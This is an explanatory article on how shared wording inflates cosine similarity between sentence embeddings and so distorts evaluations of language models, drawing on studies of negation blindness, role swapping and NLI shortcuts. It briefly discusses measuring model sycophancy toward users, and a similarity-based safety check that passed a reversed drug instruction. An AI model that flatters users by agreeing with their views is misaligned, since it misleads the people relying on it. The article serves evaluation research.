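# Word overlap as a confound in embedding-similarity measures of language model behavior

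## What does embedding similarity compute, and what is it used to show?

Embedding similarity is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how close the embeddings of two texts are. A neural network called a sentence encoder, or embedding model, turns each text into an embedding, which is a fixed-length list of numbers, and a short formula compares the two lists. Search engines use the resulting similarity to rank documents. People who evaluate large language models, the systems behind chatbots, also use it as evidence that a model agreed with its user, dodged a question or drifted from its earlier behavior.

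The embedding similarity score also rises when two texts merely share words. A reply that repeats the user's sentence with "not" added can score as a near match, while a reply that agrees in different words can score low. How badly this distorts a measurement depends on the encoder and on which texts the evaluator compares.

### From a text to a cosine

The simplest way to represent words as numbers is to give each word in the vocabulary its own coordinate, with a 1 in that place and zeros everywhere else. Karbasi (2026), in *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence*, points out that this makes all words equally unrelated, even near-synonyms. "Firm" is as far from "company" as from "giraffe". Embeddings address this by using dense vectors, and training places items with similar patterns of use near each other. However, no single coordinate has a simple meaning,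 so an evaluator can't look up a coordinate for "in favor" or "against".

A sentence encoder turns a whole text into a single vector of fixed length. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (Baidya, 2026) describes the steps. The encoder first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its layers then compute a vector for each token that depends on the tokens around it, so "bank" gets a different vector beside "river" than beside "account". Finally, a pooling step merges the token vectors into one, most often by averaging them. The small encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a common choice in this line of work, outputs 384 numbers whether the text is a four-word sentence or a paragraph.

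To compare two embeddings u and v, one takes the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products. The denominator divides out their lengths, so the score depends only on direction. Vectors that point the same way score 1, vectors at right angles score 0, and vectors that point opposite ways score −1. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine.

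The kind of closeness that embedding similarity measures depends on how the encoder was trained. Baidya gives the example of a model trained to place paraphrases close together, which might not place a question close to its correct long answer because the two use such different words. A cosine score is also not a percentage of agreement. *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (2026), which concerns judging whether a drug caused a side effect, reports cosines of about 0.30 to 0.40 between unrelated explanations, so a score of 0.4 from that encoder means roughly "unrelated".

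### Two replies about a tax

The confusion between words and meaning is easiest to see without a neural network. Suppose each text becomes a vector of word counts, one coordinate per word. A user writes:

"The new tax will hurt small firms."

Reply A is "The new tax will not hurt small firms." Reply B is "Yes, it squeezes shops like yours."

The prompt has seven distinct words, and reply A has the same seven plus "not". Their dot product u · v is therefore 7, the lengths are √7 and √8, and the cosine is 7/√56, or about 0.94, even though reply A contradicts the user. Reply B agrees with the user but shares no word with the prompt, so the dot product and the cosine are both 0.

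Lexical overlap is the degree to which two texts use the same words. A common measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words the texts share divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either. Reply A has a Jaccard similarity of 7/8 with the prompt, and reply B has 0. Cosine similarity computed from word counts ranks the two replies in the same order, and neither measure captures whether a reply agrees with the prompt.

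A neural encoder would no longer give reply B a score of 0, because "squeezes" and "hurt" occur in related contexts, as do "shops" and "firms". But some measurements suggest that this correction can fall well short of what an evaluator needs. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited software that compares two texts by cosine and acts when the score crosses a fixed threshold. In one test pair, the original text began with an instruction to withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness, and the altered version began "Administer the study drug". The audited system's encoder gave the pair a cosine of 0.9608. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a case with SONAR, another sentence encoder. Two long sentences about grant funding, identical except that one had "may" and the other "may very well", scored 0.96. When one of them was negated,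 the score rose to 0.98.

The tax replies are an extreme case, but they follow an ordinary pattern. People usually reverse a sentence's meaning by inserting or swapping a word, and restate a sentence by replacing most of its words. In Frias's test texts, natural reversals had a Jaccard similarity of about 0.72 with the original, while faithful full rewrites had about 0.06.

### Overlap as a confound

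A confound is a variable that affects the score and is correlated with the behavior of interest, so an evaluator can mistake its effect for the behavior's. If word overlap affected cosine similarity but were uncorrelated with agreement, it would only add noise, which would average out with more data. If the two are correlated, more data makes the wrong conclusion look better supported.

Similar wording can go with either the same stance or opposite stances. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, argue that people who share a stance often share wording too. When they do, a score that mostly tracks wording will seem to track stance. In Frias's reversals, texts with similar wording take opposite stances, so such a score rates opposing texts as more similar. The same encoder may therefore seem to work on one collection of texts and fail on another.

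Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, put the problem in a formula. Imagine that each embedding splits cleanly into a part c, which carries the thing one wants to measure, and a part z, which carries everything else (topic, style, vocabulary). The cosine of two texts i and j is then

cos = (cᵢ · cⱼ + zᵢ · zⱼ) / (√(‖cᵢ‖² + ‖zᵢ‖²) √(‖cⱼ‖² + ‖zⱼ‖²))

Suppose the stance part c has length 1 and the wording part z has length 3. Two texts with opposite stances and identical wording then score (−1 + 9)/10 = 0.8, while two texts with the same stance and unrelated wording score (1 + 0)/10 = 0.1. If stance has length 3 and wording has length 1, the first pair scores −0.8 and the second 0.9. Real embeddings do not separate this neatly into stance and wording, but the example shows that a general argument cannot establish which affects the score more. That depends on their relative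 size, which has to be measured for the particular encoder and texts.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is said to measure. Li and colleagues object that researchers often skip establishing it and simply compute a cosine and call it "novelty" or "creativity". A large distance between two documents may reflect a real break in ideas or a change of vocabulary, and one cannot tell which from the distance alone. In their view, even researchers who separated c from z perfectly would still have to show that the cosine is the right function of c.

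### Three designs

Evaluators of language models compare three kinds of text pairs, and each comparison needs its own assumption before it says anything about behavior.

Researchers have taken high similarity between a prompt and its response as a sign of agreement, and developers have taken it as a sign that the model answered the question. The first interpretation appears in *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment with 616 participants, most of whom talked aloud with GPT-4o about feminism. The researchers embedded every turn with all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and measured its cosine distance from the user's turns taken together. They wrote that the model's convergence toward the user can act as "a subtle form of affirmation and implicit sycophantic alignment". (A model is sycophantic when it agrees with a view because the user holds it.) They called this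 analysis exploratory and coded sycophancy itself by another method.

Developers use embedding similarity for routine checks of whether an output is relevant to its prompt. Protect AI's *Relevance Scanner* embeds both texts and compares their cosine similarity with a threshold, 0.5 in the example code. WhyLabs' *LLM Monitoring Modules* describes the same comparison as a default metric in which a higher score means a more relevant response. Both companies illustrate it with a question about mitochondria and a reply about the Eiffel Tower. This case is easy because the reply differs from the question in both topic and vocabulary. A fluent paragraph about mitochondria that never states their function would be a harder case.

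High similarity between a prompt and a reply indicates agreement only if replies that endorse the user's view lie closer to the prompt than replies on the same topic that reject it. Low similarity indicates evasion only if replies that give the requested information lie closer to the question than on-topic replies that withhold it. In both cases, echoing (reusing the prompt's wording in the reply) must not produce the difference by itself.

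Some developers compare the user's question with generated questions instead of with the response itself. Ragas, a toolkit for evaluating language-model applications, has a language model write the questions that the response would answer, three by default. *SCORE* (2026) adapts this method by generating five questions and masking specific terms in the answer, because the question and answer tend to share specialist terms.

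The prompt-response comparison has also gone into a published quality score. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, tested general and medical language models on Med-HALT, a benchmark for false or fabricated medical content. They embedded the question, the correct option and the model's output with UMLSBERT, an encoder for medical text. The cosine of output and correct option gave an "answer similarity", the cosine of output and question gave a "question similarity", and the combined score was their plain average:

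combined score = (answer similarity + question similarity) / 2

Half of the score is prompt-response similarity, so an output that only restates the question, with a question similarity near 1, scores about 0.5 before adding any medical content. A correct one-word answer with an answer similarity of 1 and a question similarity of 0.2 scores only 0.6. Kim and colleagues found that the best general models scored between 0.7 and 0.9 and the specialized medical models between 0.1 and 0.4. The score correlated strongly with resistance to hallucination, and they interpreted high similarity as reflecting deeper understanding of medical concepts. That may be right, but models that write fluent prose in the question's own terms would also score higher, and a correlation across models cannot separate the two explanations. The study's separate hallucination score avoids this problem because it gives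 one point for a correct prediction and subtracts a quarter point for a wrong one.

When a response is compared with an earlier one, a low similarity score is supposed to show drift, a change in behavior relative to a baseline, and a high score is supposed to show stability. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) is a protocol for asking a model the same question repeatedly to see whether its brand recommendations stay the same. It uses Jaccard similarity to measure the overlap between sets and embedding cosine to compare full responses. Frantzi and colleagues used this design within a conversation, with the speakers' opening turns as the baseline. The safety check that missed the study-drug reversal made a similar comparison between a rewritten instruction and the original, and flagged the rewrite only when the cosine fell below 0.60.

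Language models seldom phrase an answer the same way twice, so some embedding distance between two runs is normal. To detect a change in behavior, an evaluator needs to know how much distance ordinary rewording produces, because the change has to produce more. Vendors nevertheless publish fixed cut-offs, such as the cosine distance of 0.15 that Frias records.

When a response is compared with a reference answer, a high score is taken to show that the response is correct, or that the model agrees with an expert. *A-VERT* (2025) describes one such metric, SemScore, which is the cosine between the embeddings of a model's response and a target response. The pharmacovigilance study compared explanations by a model and a human expert in the same way, and called the result "reasoning agreement". According to Frias's survey, the corresponding evaluator in LlamaIndex, a widely used programming framework,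 accepts an answer at a cosine of 0.8.

For similarity to a reference answer to measure correctness, correct answers must lie closer to the reference than incorrect ones do, including incorrect ones that reuse its wording. For example, if the reference answer is "withhold the drug," a correct paraphrase should score higher than "administer the drug." An evaluator can check this condition fairly easily by scoring a few deliberately wrong answers, since the reference already determines what counts as correct.

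### Why people choose it

Much of the appeal of embedding similarity is that it takes little compute. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) explains that an encoder has to process each document only once, and comparing every pair afterwards is fast arithmetic. Protect AI's timings for a short input average about 36 milliseconds on an ordinary cloud server with an optimized encoder. The same encoder also gives the same two texts the same cosine every time, whereas human raters tire and differ. Nor does the method need labels, so nobody has to read the conversations and mark which replies agreed.

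Embedding similarity is also attractive because it does not depend on an LLM judge, a language model that scores texts by written instructions. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) studies how to change a model's behavior by altering its internal activity. The researchers worried that their judge's scores might contain artifacts, so they also measured the embedding similarity between the altered model's outputs and those of a well-behaved baseline. A second measure with different faults is a sensible check, but it helps only if those faults do not happen to favor the same result.

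The argument for validity rests on the belief that embeddings capture meaning regardless of wording. *Assessing Reliability of BERT-Based Models on Question Answering Tasks* (2026) states that cosine similarity stays effective when the wording varies, unlike BLEU and ROUGE, two older metrics that count shared words and phrases. This is partly right, since an encoder can give credit to a paraphrase that a word count would score at zero. But an evaluator also needs a low score when a text keeps the words but reverses the meaning.

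A modest precaution is to report a word-based score alongside the embedding score. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) reported both for 30,338 comparisons between human and model replies to the same preceding turn. Both scores were cosine similarities, one between all-MiniLM-L6-v2 embeddings and the other between TF-IDF vectors, which are word counts with extra weight on rarer words. If the two scores are correlated, the embedding score may measure little more than shared words.

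## Why do sentence encoders treat shared words as shared meaning?

Sentence encoders learn what counts as similar from pairs of texts, such as a question and its answer. During training, the encoder has to pick each text's partner out of a set of texts. The other texts are nearly always about something else, so matching the topic is usually enough. As a result, words that name a topic have a large effect on the embedding, while a small word that reverses a claim can have very little. Encoders with the same architecture can differ sharply in how much "not" changes the embedding, depending on the pairs they were trained on.

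### From token vectors to one vector

In most encoders, according to Sentence Transformers' *Training Overview*, the documentation of a software library for building them, the token vectors come from a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. With mean pooling, the usual way of merging them, a text whose n tokens have the vectors e₁, …, eₙ gets the embedding

s = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n

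Suppose a second text has m tokens with the vectors e′₁, …, e′ₘ and the embedding s′. Kurita, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Learning-based Sentence Encoders Implicitly Weight Informative Words*, expand the dot product of two such embeddings, which is the numerator of the cosine, into a sum over pairs of tokens:

s · s′ = (1 / nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ (eᵢ · e′ⱼ)

The dot product of the two text embeddings is therefore the average of the dot products between each token in one text and each token in the other. If every word had the same vector in all contexts, with length 1 and at right angles to the vectors of all other words, the cosine would equal the word-count cosine. That was 0.94 in the tax example, where "not" was one word in eight.

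In real encoders, token vectors depend on context. The transformer can let "not" change the vector for "hurt" before the averaging, so pooling alone doesn't prevent an encoder from representing negation. *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (Möller, Nikolaev and Padó, 2023) splits a similarity score into contributions from pairs of tokens, and in one of its examples the encoder matched "not … good" in one sentence with "bad" in the other. Over 1,000 test pairs, the 5 percent of token pairs with the largest contributions added up to 77 percent of the score on average, but this share varied very widely, and reconstructing the score reliably required at least 78 percent of the token pairs. The strongest contributions came mostly from nouns and verbs. Möller and colleagues had to modify and retrain the encoder to make the split exact, so their numbers are only a rough guide to off-the-shelf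 encoders.

Not every encoder takes a plain average of its token vectors. Many newer encoders start from a large language model, and Nie, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *A Text is Worth Several Tokens*, list two other common choices for these: using only the last token's vector, or taking a weighted average that gives later tokens more weight. What the token vectors contain when they are pooled depends on training.

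### The contrastive loss

Contrastive training pulls the embeddings of paired texts together and pushes those of other texts apart. It does so by lowering a loss, a number that is small when the encoder does the training task well. The standard choice is InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced for speech, images and text alike. For a text q, its partner d⁺ and a set of other texts d⁻, the version for text encoders is

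L = −log [ exp(cos(q, d⁺)/τ) / ( exp(cos(q, d⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(cos(q, d⁻)/τ) ) ]

The numerator contains the cosine between q and its true partner. The denominator repeats that term and adds one for each of the other texts, called negatives. The temperature τ is a small positive number that magnifies differences between cosines. At τ = 0.05, raising a cosine by 0.1 multiplies its term by about 7.4. The fraction lies between 0 and 1 and serves as the probability the encoder assigns to the true partner. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, so it is 0 when the probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls.

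Much of what an encoder learns depends on where the negatives come from. The easiest source is the training batch, the group of pairs processed together. Each text's negatives are the partners of all the other texts in the batch. *GRACE* (2025), a paper on training text encoders, describes this as common practice but adds that the method depends critically on finding hard negatives, wrong texts that are difficult to tell from the right one.

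According to its Hugging Face model card, the widely used encoder *all-mpnet-base-v2* was trained to pick a sentence's partner out of "randomly sampled other sentences". Each batch held 1,024 pairs, so the encoder had to pick each partner from 1,024 candidates.

### Why topic words are enough

An encoder that registers only topic might give the question "Does the new tax hurt small firms?" a cosine of 0.6 with its true answer and 0.1 with each of 1,023 random texts about parrots, guitars and so on. At τ = 0.05, the true answer's term is exp(12), or about 163,000, and the other 1,023 terms add up to about 7,600. The encoder therefore assigns the true answer a probability of 0.96, and the loss is about 0.05. Training has almost nothing left to correct, even though the encoder can't distinguish a yes from a no.

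If the opposite answer to the same question replaces one of the random texts, a topic-only encoder gives it 0.6 as well, so the probability of the true partner falls to 0.49 and the loss rises roughly sixteenfold, to about 0.72. The encoder can then lower the loss much further only by representing the answer's meaning. But a random draw from more than a billion pairs will hardly ever put the opposite answer in the same batch.

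*SDA* (2022), a paper on training encoders with altered sentences, likewise attributes the problem to the usual negatives, which are unrelated to the original sentence and so let the encoder take a "textual shortcut". It generates a negated version of every training sentence and uses it as a negative, and *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) takes a similar approach. *SNCSE* (2022) measures the shortcut's effect in SimCSE, an encoder whose unsupervised version learns to match a sentence with a slightly perturbed embedding of itself and to separate it from random sentences. For 5,000 sentences and their negations, SimCSE's cosine similarities peaked at 0.93.

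Kurita and colleagues go further and derive which words such training favors. Suppose the word w occurs in a sentence. The words of the sentence's partner then tend to be ones that keep company with w, while the words of a random negative follow their ordinary frequencies in the language. How useful w is for telling the two apart is the gap between these distributions, its information gain:

KL(w) = Σᵥ P(v | w) log [ P(v | w) / P(v) ]

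Here P(v) is the overall frequency of a word v, and P(v | w) is its frequency in sentences that contain w. For "the", the two are almost the same, so the gain is close to zero. For "NLP", the gain is large because the word indicates the topic. The word "not" appears in sentences on every subject, so it should also have little weight.

The proof shows that, at the optimum of a simplified version of the loss, half the squared length of a word's vector is approximately KL(w). Mean pooling adds the vectors up, so longer vectors pull the embedding further in their own direction. The proof assumes that the partner is the same sentence again, the negatives are random, similarity is a plain dot product, and context has no effect on the token vectors. The last assumption is a serious limitation, because context is how a transformer could handle "not".

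Kurita and colleagues estimated how much each word contributed to the embedding in nine encoders, and checked how well information gain predicted that contribution. In the model that became all-mpnet-base-v2, information gain explained 0.6 percent of the variance in word weights before contrastive training and 21.6 percent after it. In most of the other encoders, the figure rose from close to zero to around 30 percent. In the sentence "a man is playing guitar", SimCSE's training raised the weight of "guitar" and lowered that of "is". Contrastive training therefore tends to make encoders weight words by information gain, but most of the variation in word weights has other causes.

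Encoders built from large language models show something similar. Nie and colleagues passed embeddings from eight such encoders through the original language models' output layers, which normally turn a vector into scores for possible next words. The highest-scoring words were key words of the text or close relatives of them. For "What diseases are parrots prone to?" they included "disease", "birds" and the word fragment "suscept". "Birds" isn't in the question, so an embedding holds more than a list of the text's own words. Before the models were converted into encoders, the top words were often fillers such as "and" and "the". Nie and colleagues also built a search method that kept only the key words, and it reached about 80 percent of the full embedding's search performance.

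### Who did what to whom

If an embedding mostly reflects which things a text mentions, it should change little when those things swap roles. Nikolaev and Padó (2023) tested this in *Representation biases in sentence transformers*, using sentences generated from templates. They compared two encoders, all-mpnet-base-v2 and all-distilroberta-v1, with the averaged token vectors of BERT, an older language model without contrastive training.

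The simplest template had a determiner, a subject, an adverb, a verb and a punctuation mark, as in "The cat quickly appears." With eight nouns, four verbs and two options for everything else, it produced 256 sentences and 32,640 pairs. For every pair, Nikolaev and Padó computed the cosine and converted it to a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations above or below the average pair. They then fitted a linear regression:

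z(cosine) = b₀ + b₁·SameSubject + b₂·SameVerb + b₃·SameAdverb + b₄·SameDeterminer + b₅·SamePunctuation

Each variable is 1 if the two sentences share that part and 0 if they don't. Its coefficient is the number of standard deviations that sharing the part adds to the score, with the other variables held constant.

For all-mpnet-base-v2, sharing the subject added 2.26 to the similarity score and sharing the verb added 0.74. The adverb added 0.33, the punctuation mark (a full stop or an exclamation mark) 0.24 and the determiner 0.07. Together, the five variables explained 67 percent of the variance in the scores. On these numbers, "The cat quickly appears." is closer to "The cat slowly vanishes." than to "The dog quickly appears.", because a shared subject adds more than a shared verb and adverb combined (2.26 against 1.07). The effects were more even for averaged BERT vectors, at 1.27 for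 the subject, 0.58 for the verb and 0.84 for the punctuation mark. The determiner and punctuation mark therefore mattered much less in all-mpnet-base-v2, which is contrastively trained, and the subject mattered much more. A repeat with entirely different words gave 2.15 for the subject and 1.02 for the verb.

The next template added an object, as in "The robot slowly chases the machine." Nikolaev and Padó now distinguished sentence pairs that shared both nouns in the same roles from pairs that shared them in swapped roles. The baseline was a pair with no nouns in common.

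| What the two sentences share | all-mpnet-base-v2 | Averaged BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Adverb | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Verb | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Object only | 1.31 | 0.69 |
| Subject only | 1.44 | 0.75 |
| Both nouns, roles swapped | 2.85 | 1.39 |
| Both nouns, roles kept | 2.98 | 1.60 |

Swapping subject and object lowers the similarity score by 0.13 standard deviations, while changing "slowly" to "quickly" lowers it by 0.49, almost four times as much. The coefficients are also nearly additive. Those for one shared subject and one shared object sum to 2.75, close to the value for sharing both nouns in either order. The score therefore behaves much as if the encoder represented which nouns appear in the sentence but not which is the subject and which is the object.

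Evaluators of language models often need to know who did what to whom. "The assistant corrected the user" and "The user corrected the assistant" describe opposite events, but if the template results carry over, their embeddings will be almost as close as those of two sentences that describe the same event.

Longer templates gave the same result. For sentences in which a man does three things to three animals, a regression on which word stood in which position explained 11 percent of the variance in the scores, while a regression on the numbers of shared nouns and shared verbs, regardless of position, explained 65 percent. Whether the same verb went with the same noun made almost no difference.

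One template comes closer to expressing an opinion: "Abandoning the project was a real mistake." Sharing "mistake" added 0.99, sharing "the project" 1.01 and sharing "abandoning" 0.82, so the word that carries the judgment counts about as much as the words that name its object. Changing "mistake" to "triumph" would lower the score about as much as changing "the project" to "the plan", and an evaluator who saw only the lower score could not tell which had changed. The regression fitted these sentences less well, explaining 50 percent of the variance.

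Nikolaev and Padó conclude that the encoders capture the topic of a sentence much better than the claim made about it. They attribute this to the training data rather than the architecture. Questions and online conversations repeatedly mention the same people and things, while the actions and properties vary, so nouns are the best guide to which texts belong together. This explanation is plausible, but the training data is too large for anyone to check it by reading through the texts.

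Nikolaev and Padó's study is limited by its short, artificial sentences. They also never replaced a word with a synonym, so their regressions cannot separate sensitivity to a word from sensitivity to its meaning. Work on Japanese suggests that the written form matters too. In *Simulating Spreading Activation*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2026) rewrote 2,106 short scenario titles in kana, the phonetic script, which changes neither the words nor their pronunciation. A multilingual MPNet encoder gave the kana versions lower similarity scores with the originals than it gave English translations, and its scores rose strongly with the share of characters in common.

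### Training data and negation

HEROS, a set of test sentences, covers the gaps that the templates left: synonyms, antonyms and negation. Chiang, Chuang and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS*, started from 1,000 Reddit comments and changed each in six ways. Every change produced a minimal pair, two texts that differ in one controlled respect, so HEROS has six subsets of 1,000 pairs. For the comment "And that is why it is (or was) illegal." the altered versions were:

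- a synonym ("illegitimate")
- an antonym ("legal")
- another word that a language model filled in ("here")
- a typo ("illiegal")
- a negated main verb ("that is not why it is")
- a negation at the place of the antonym ("not illegal")

Chiang and colleagues chose the synonyms and antonyms by hand, which took 72 hours. They then ran about 60 encoders on the pairs. Since some encoders give even unrelated sentences a high cosine, they rescaled each score by the average cosine of 250,000 random pairs:

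normalized cosine = (cosine − average) / (1 − average)

Suppose random pairs from an encoder have an average cosine of 0.2. If scores are rescaled so that this average becomes 0 and identical embeddings score 1, a pair with a cosine of 0.9 scores 0.875.

HEROS deliberately has no correct similarity scores, because how close two sentences should be depends on the task. Someone searching for documents about whether a practice is illegal may want to find both the texts that call it illegal and those that call it legal, but someone looking for paraphrases would want those texts to be far apart. Researchers can still compare how an encoder orders the subsets. An encoder that captures a sentence's claim should place the synonym version closer to the original than the negated version.

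Whether an encoder did so depended mainly on its training data. Encoders trained only on question-answer pairs barely reacted to negation, while those trained on paraphrase collections reacted strongly to both negations and antonyms. Chiang and colleagues attribute this to the natural language inference (NLI) data in those collections. NLI is the task of deciding whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. In contrastive training, the contradicting sentence can serve as a hard negative, which has the same role as the opposite answer in the tax calculation above.

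The remaining large group had learned from all the pairs its developers could collect, 1.17 billion of them. These encoders were insensitive to negation again, and most of them placed a sentence closer to its negation than to a version with one synonym. They had seen NLI data too, but very little. Chiang and colleagues put its share at 0.24 percent, and the counts that Hugging Face lists, 277,230 NLI examples in the whole collection, come to only about 0.02 percent. (The developers sampled the datasets with different weights, so the share that the encoder met in training may differ from both figures.)

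The comparison is persuasive because some architectures appear in all three groups. MiniLM L6, with 22 million parameters, and MPNet each have a question-answer version, a paraphrase version and an all-pairs version. Training also made a difference for encoders without labeled training pairs. Almost all of them were insensitive to negation, and additional training on NLI data sharply lowered their scores for negations and antonyms while raising those for synonyms. Architecture still has some effect. The smallest MiniLM, with three layers, had paraphrase training but still placed negations closer than synonyms, perhaps because it is too small to represent the difference.

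HEROS and the template study are both from 2023, and the encoders they cover are older. Later encoders need their own tests, although *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports "negation blindness" in newer general-purpose encoders too. The 2023 results remain relevant because people still use the older encoders. For example, the 2026 experiment that linked a chatbot's convergence toward its users to sycophancy used all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which belongs to the all-pairs group.

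### Why "yes" and "no" earn the same reward

Question-answer training pairs each question with an answer someone gave. "Does the new tax hurt small firms?" could be paired with either "Yes, it hurts them badly" or "No, it does not hurt them." Chiang and colleagues say the question-answer encoders ignore negation because a negated answer may still be a valid answer to the question.

A result by van den Oord and colleagues makes the point exact. They showed that InfoNCE is lowest when the score of each candidate, here exp(cos(q, d)/τ), is proportional to

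p(d | q) / p(d)

The numerator is the probability that text d is the partner of question q, and the denominator is the probability of drawing d at random. If the yes and no answers are equally common as partners of the question, and equally common overall, their ratios are equal, so the best possible encoder gives both answers the same cosine with the question.

Unequal frequencies change the ideal cosines only a little. If the yes answer is three times as likely as the no answer to be the partner, their ideal cosines differ by τ · ln 3, which is 0.055 at τ = 0.05. An answer whose ratio is 100,000 times that of a text about parrots should have a cosine higher by τ · ln 100,000, or about 0.58. Under this loss, the ideal difference between on-topic and off-topic text is therefore about ten times the difference between yes and no. A real encoder only approximates this ideal, partly because a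 cosine cannot exceed 1.

Reddit comments supply 726 million of the 1.17 billion pairs used to train all-mpnet-base-v2, about 62 percent. A reply on Reddit may support the comment above it, attack it or joke about it, and training treats all three equally as correct matches. An encoder trained this way learns to give a high prompt-response score to a reply that belongs with the prompt, whether or not the reply endorses what the prompt says.

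The same ratio suggests that a low score could catch a generic evasion but may miss one that is specific to the question. "I can't help with that" fits almost any question, so it is hardly more likely after this question than in general, and its ratio is close to 1. A paragraph about taxes and small firms that never says whether the tax hurts them fits this question and few others, so its ratio, and therefore its ideal cosine, can be as high as that of a real answer.

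## Why did good benchmark scores not rule this out?

In most benchmarks for sentence encoders, texts with similar meanings also share many words. An encoder can therefore score well by registering the wording, the meaning or a mixture of the two, and the score does not show which. Researchers had found the same problem a few years earlier in natural language inference, where models did well on the usual test sets but failed almost completely on pairs of sentences that used the same words to mean different things.

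Tests of this kind now exist for encoders too. Newer encoders score much higher than older ones on some of them, but rewording a text without changing its meaning still lowers even strong encoders' scores by several points.

### Shortcuts in inference models

The first sentence of an NLI pair is the premise, and the second is the hypothesis. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were relying on heuristics, rules of thumb that often give the right label without any real inference. They tested for three:

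- The lexical overlap heuristic assumes that a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. "The doctors visited the lawyer" would then entail "The lawyer visited the doctors."
- The subsequence heuristic assumes that a premise entails any unbroken stretch of itself. "The senator near the lawyer danced" would entail "The lawyer danced."
- The constituent heuristic assumes that a premise entails any complete phrase or clause inside it. "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" would entail "The actor slept."

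These rules usually give the right answer. In MNLI, a large training collection of sentence pairs from several genres, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 examples in which the lexical overlap heuristic gives the right label and 261 in which it gives the wrong one. A model that followed the heuristic would be right in 89 percent of the cases the heuristic covers. About half of the exceptions (133) have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, such as "I don't care" followed by "I care". A model could use a separate rule to label such pairs as contradictions and keep the heuristic everywhere else.

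The test set HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) removes this advantage. For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote ten sentence templates, five where the heuristic gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, and generated 1,000 pairs from each. They tested four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, all of which had done well on MNLI's own test set. The models were nearly always right when the premise entailed the hypothesis. When it did not, their accuracy was below 10 percent in most cases, although guessing would have given 50 percent. BERT got 0 percent right when the subject and object changed places, and 39 percent right on pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist", which does not entail "The actor saw the doctor".

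McCoy and colleagues attribute the failures mostly to the training data. Earlier work had found that BERT could distinguish subjects from objects well enough to match verbs to their subjects, and adding HANS-like examples to the training set made the failures less severe. Whether encoders react to "not" likewise depends mainly on their training data.

Crowd workers wrote MNLI's test items in the same way as its training items, so a shortcut that worked on the training items also worked on the test items. BERT dates from 2018, so its HANS scores are no guide to current language models, but a newer model could still use a shortcut to score well on a test set built this way.

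### Clues in half of the item

Clues other than word overlap can also stand in for meaning. To build MNLI and an older collection called SNLI, researchers showed crowd workers a premise and asked for three hypotheses: one that must be true, one that might be true and one that must be false. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premise, it should have done no better than always choosing the most common label, which gives about 35 percent. The classifier reached 67.0 percent on SNLI, and 53.9 and 52.3 percent on MNLI's two test sets.

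The workers often wrote false hypotheses by using words like "nobody" and "never", or by saying that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. The instructions for SNLI included the example "There are animals outdoors", and both "animal" and "outdoors" became signs of entailment. Word overlap also predicted entailment. In SNLI, 8.8 percent of the entailed hypotheses consisted entirely of words from the premise, compared with 0.2 percent of the others. So if the three labels are equally common, a hypothesis with no new words is an entailment about 96 percent of the time.

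Gururangan and colleagues then split the test items into those the hypothesis-only classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best of three full NLI models scored 93.4 percent on the first group of SNLI items and 72.7 percent on the second. Its overall score of 86.5 percent hid this difference. They warned against simply deleting the easy items, because removing every contradiction that contains "no" would leave the word mostly in the other two classes, making it a clue that an item is not a contradiction.

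Poliak and colleagues ran similar tests in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018). According to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019), their hypothesis-only model did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten datasets. Later hypothesis-only models have been slightly more accurate. *IndoNLI* (2021) reports accuracies of about 62 percent for MNLI and 69 percent for SNLI. Careful writing helps, since on IndoNLI's own Indonesian data, hypothesis-only models did much worse on items experts wrote under a stricter protocol than on items by lay writers.

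*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) studied the same problem in paraphrase detection, which is closer to what sentence encoders do. Existing paraphrase collections lacked pairs that share many words but differ in meaning, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". Zhang, Baldridge and He produced 108,463 pairs with high overlap by swapping words and by translating sentences into another language and back. Human raters then judged which pairs were paraphrases and which were not. The best models trained on the existing collections scored below 40 percent on the new pairs. With PAWS examples added to their training data, they reached 85 percent and did no worse on the older tests. Models that could not relate distant words to each other failed even with the new examples, so the training data was only part of the explanation.

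### One correlation for many kinds of similarity

Semantic textual similarity (STS) benchmarks are the usual test of whether an encoder's cosines mean anything. People rate how similar two sentences are, typically from 0 to 5, and the benchmark compares their ratings with the encoder's cosines over many pairs. The usual summary is Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on how the two measures order the pairs. If there are no ties, it is

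ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of pairs, and dᵢ is the difference between pair i's rank by human rating and its rank by cosine. The formula gives 1 when the two rankings are identical.

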